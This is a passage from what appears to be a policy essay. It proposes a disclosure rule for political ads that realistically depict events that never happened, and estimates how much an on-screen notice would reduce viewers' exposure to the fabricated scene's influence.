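A rule built from the better-supported features would depend less on the campaign's state of mind. If the ad realistically showed a real person saying or doing something that never happened, the campaign would have to put a sentence such as "This never happened" on screen during that scene, next to the payer's name it already displayed. The ad would not need to list donors, because a candidate's committee already reports them and voters know whose ad it is. The campaign would also file a copy in a public archive and declare that it contained such a scene. If the campaign left the notice off, the person shown could get a ruling within days, and a judge could order the campaign to add the notice to every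 copy still running. If the scene was an obvious caricature, the campaign would not have to do anything more.

Full compliance would have had a limited effect on viewers in a feed. If 30% of them took in the notice, and it worked as well on them as Clark and Lewandowsky's warning did, it would remove about 19% of the scene's influence (0.30 × 0.63). A reporter who found the declaration in the archive, or an opponent who cited it in a reply, might reduce that influence more.
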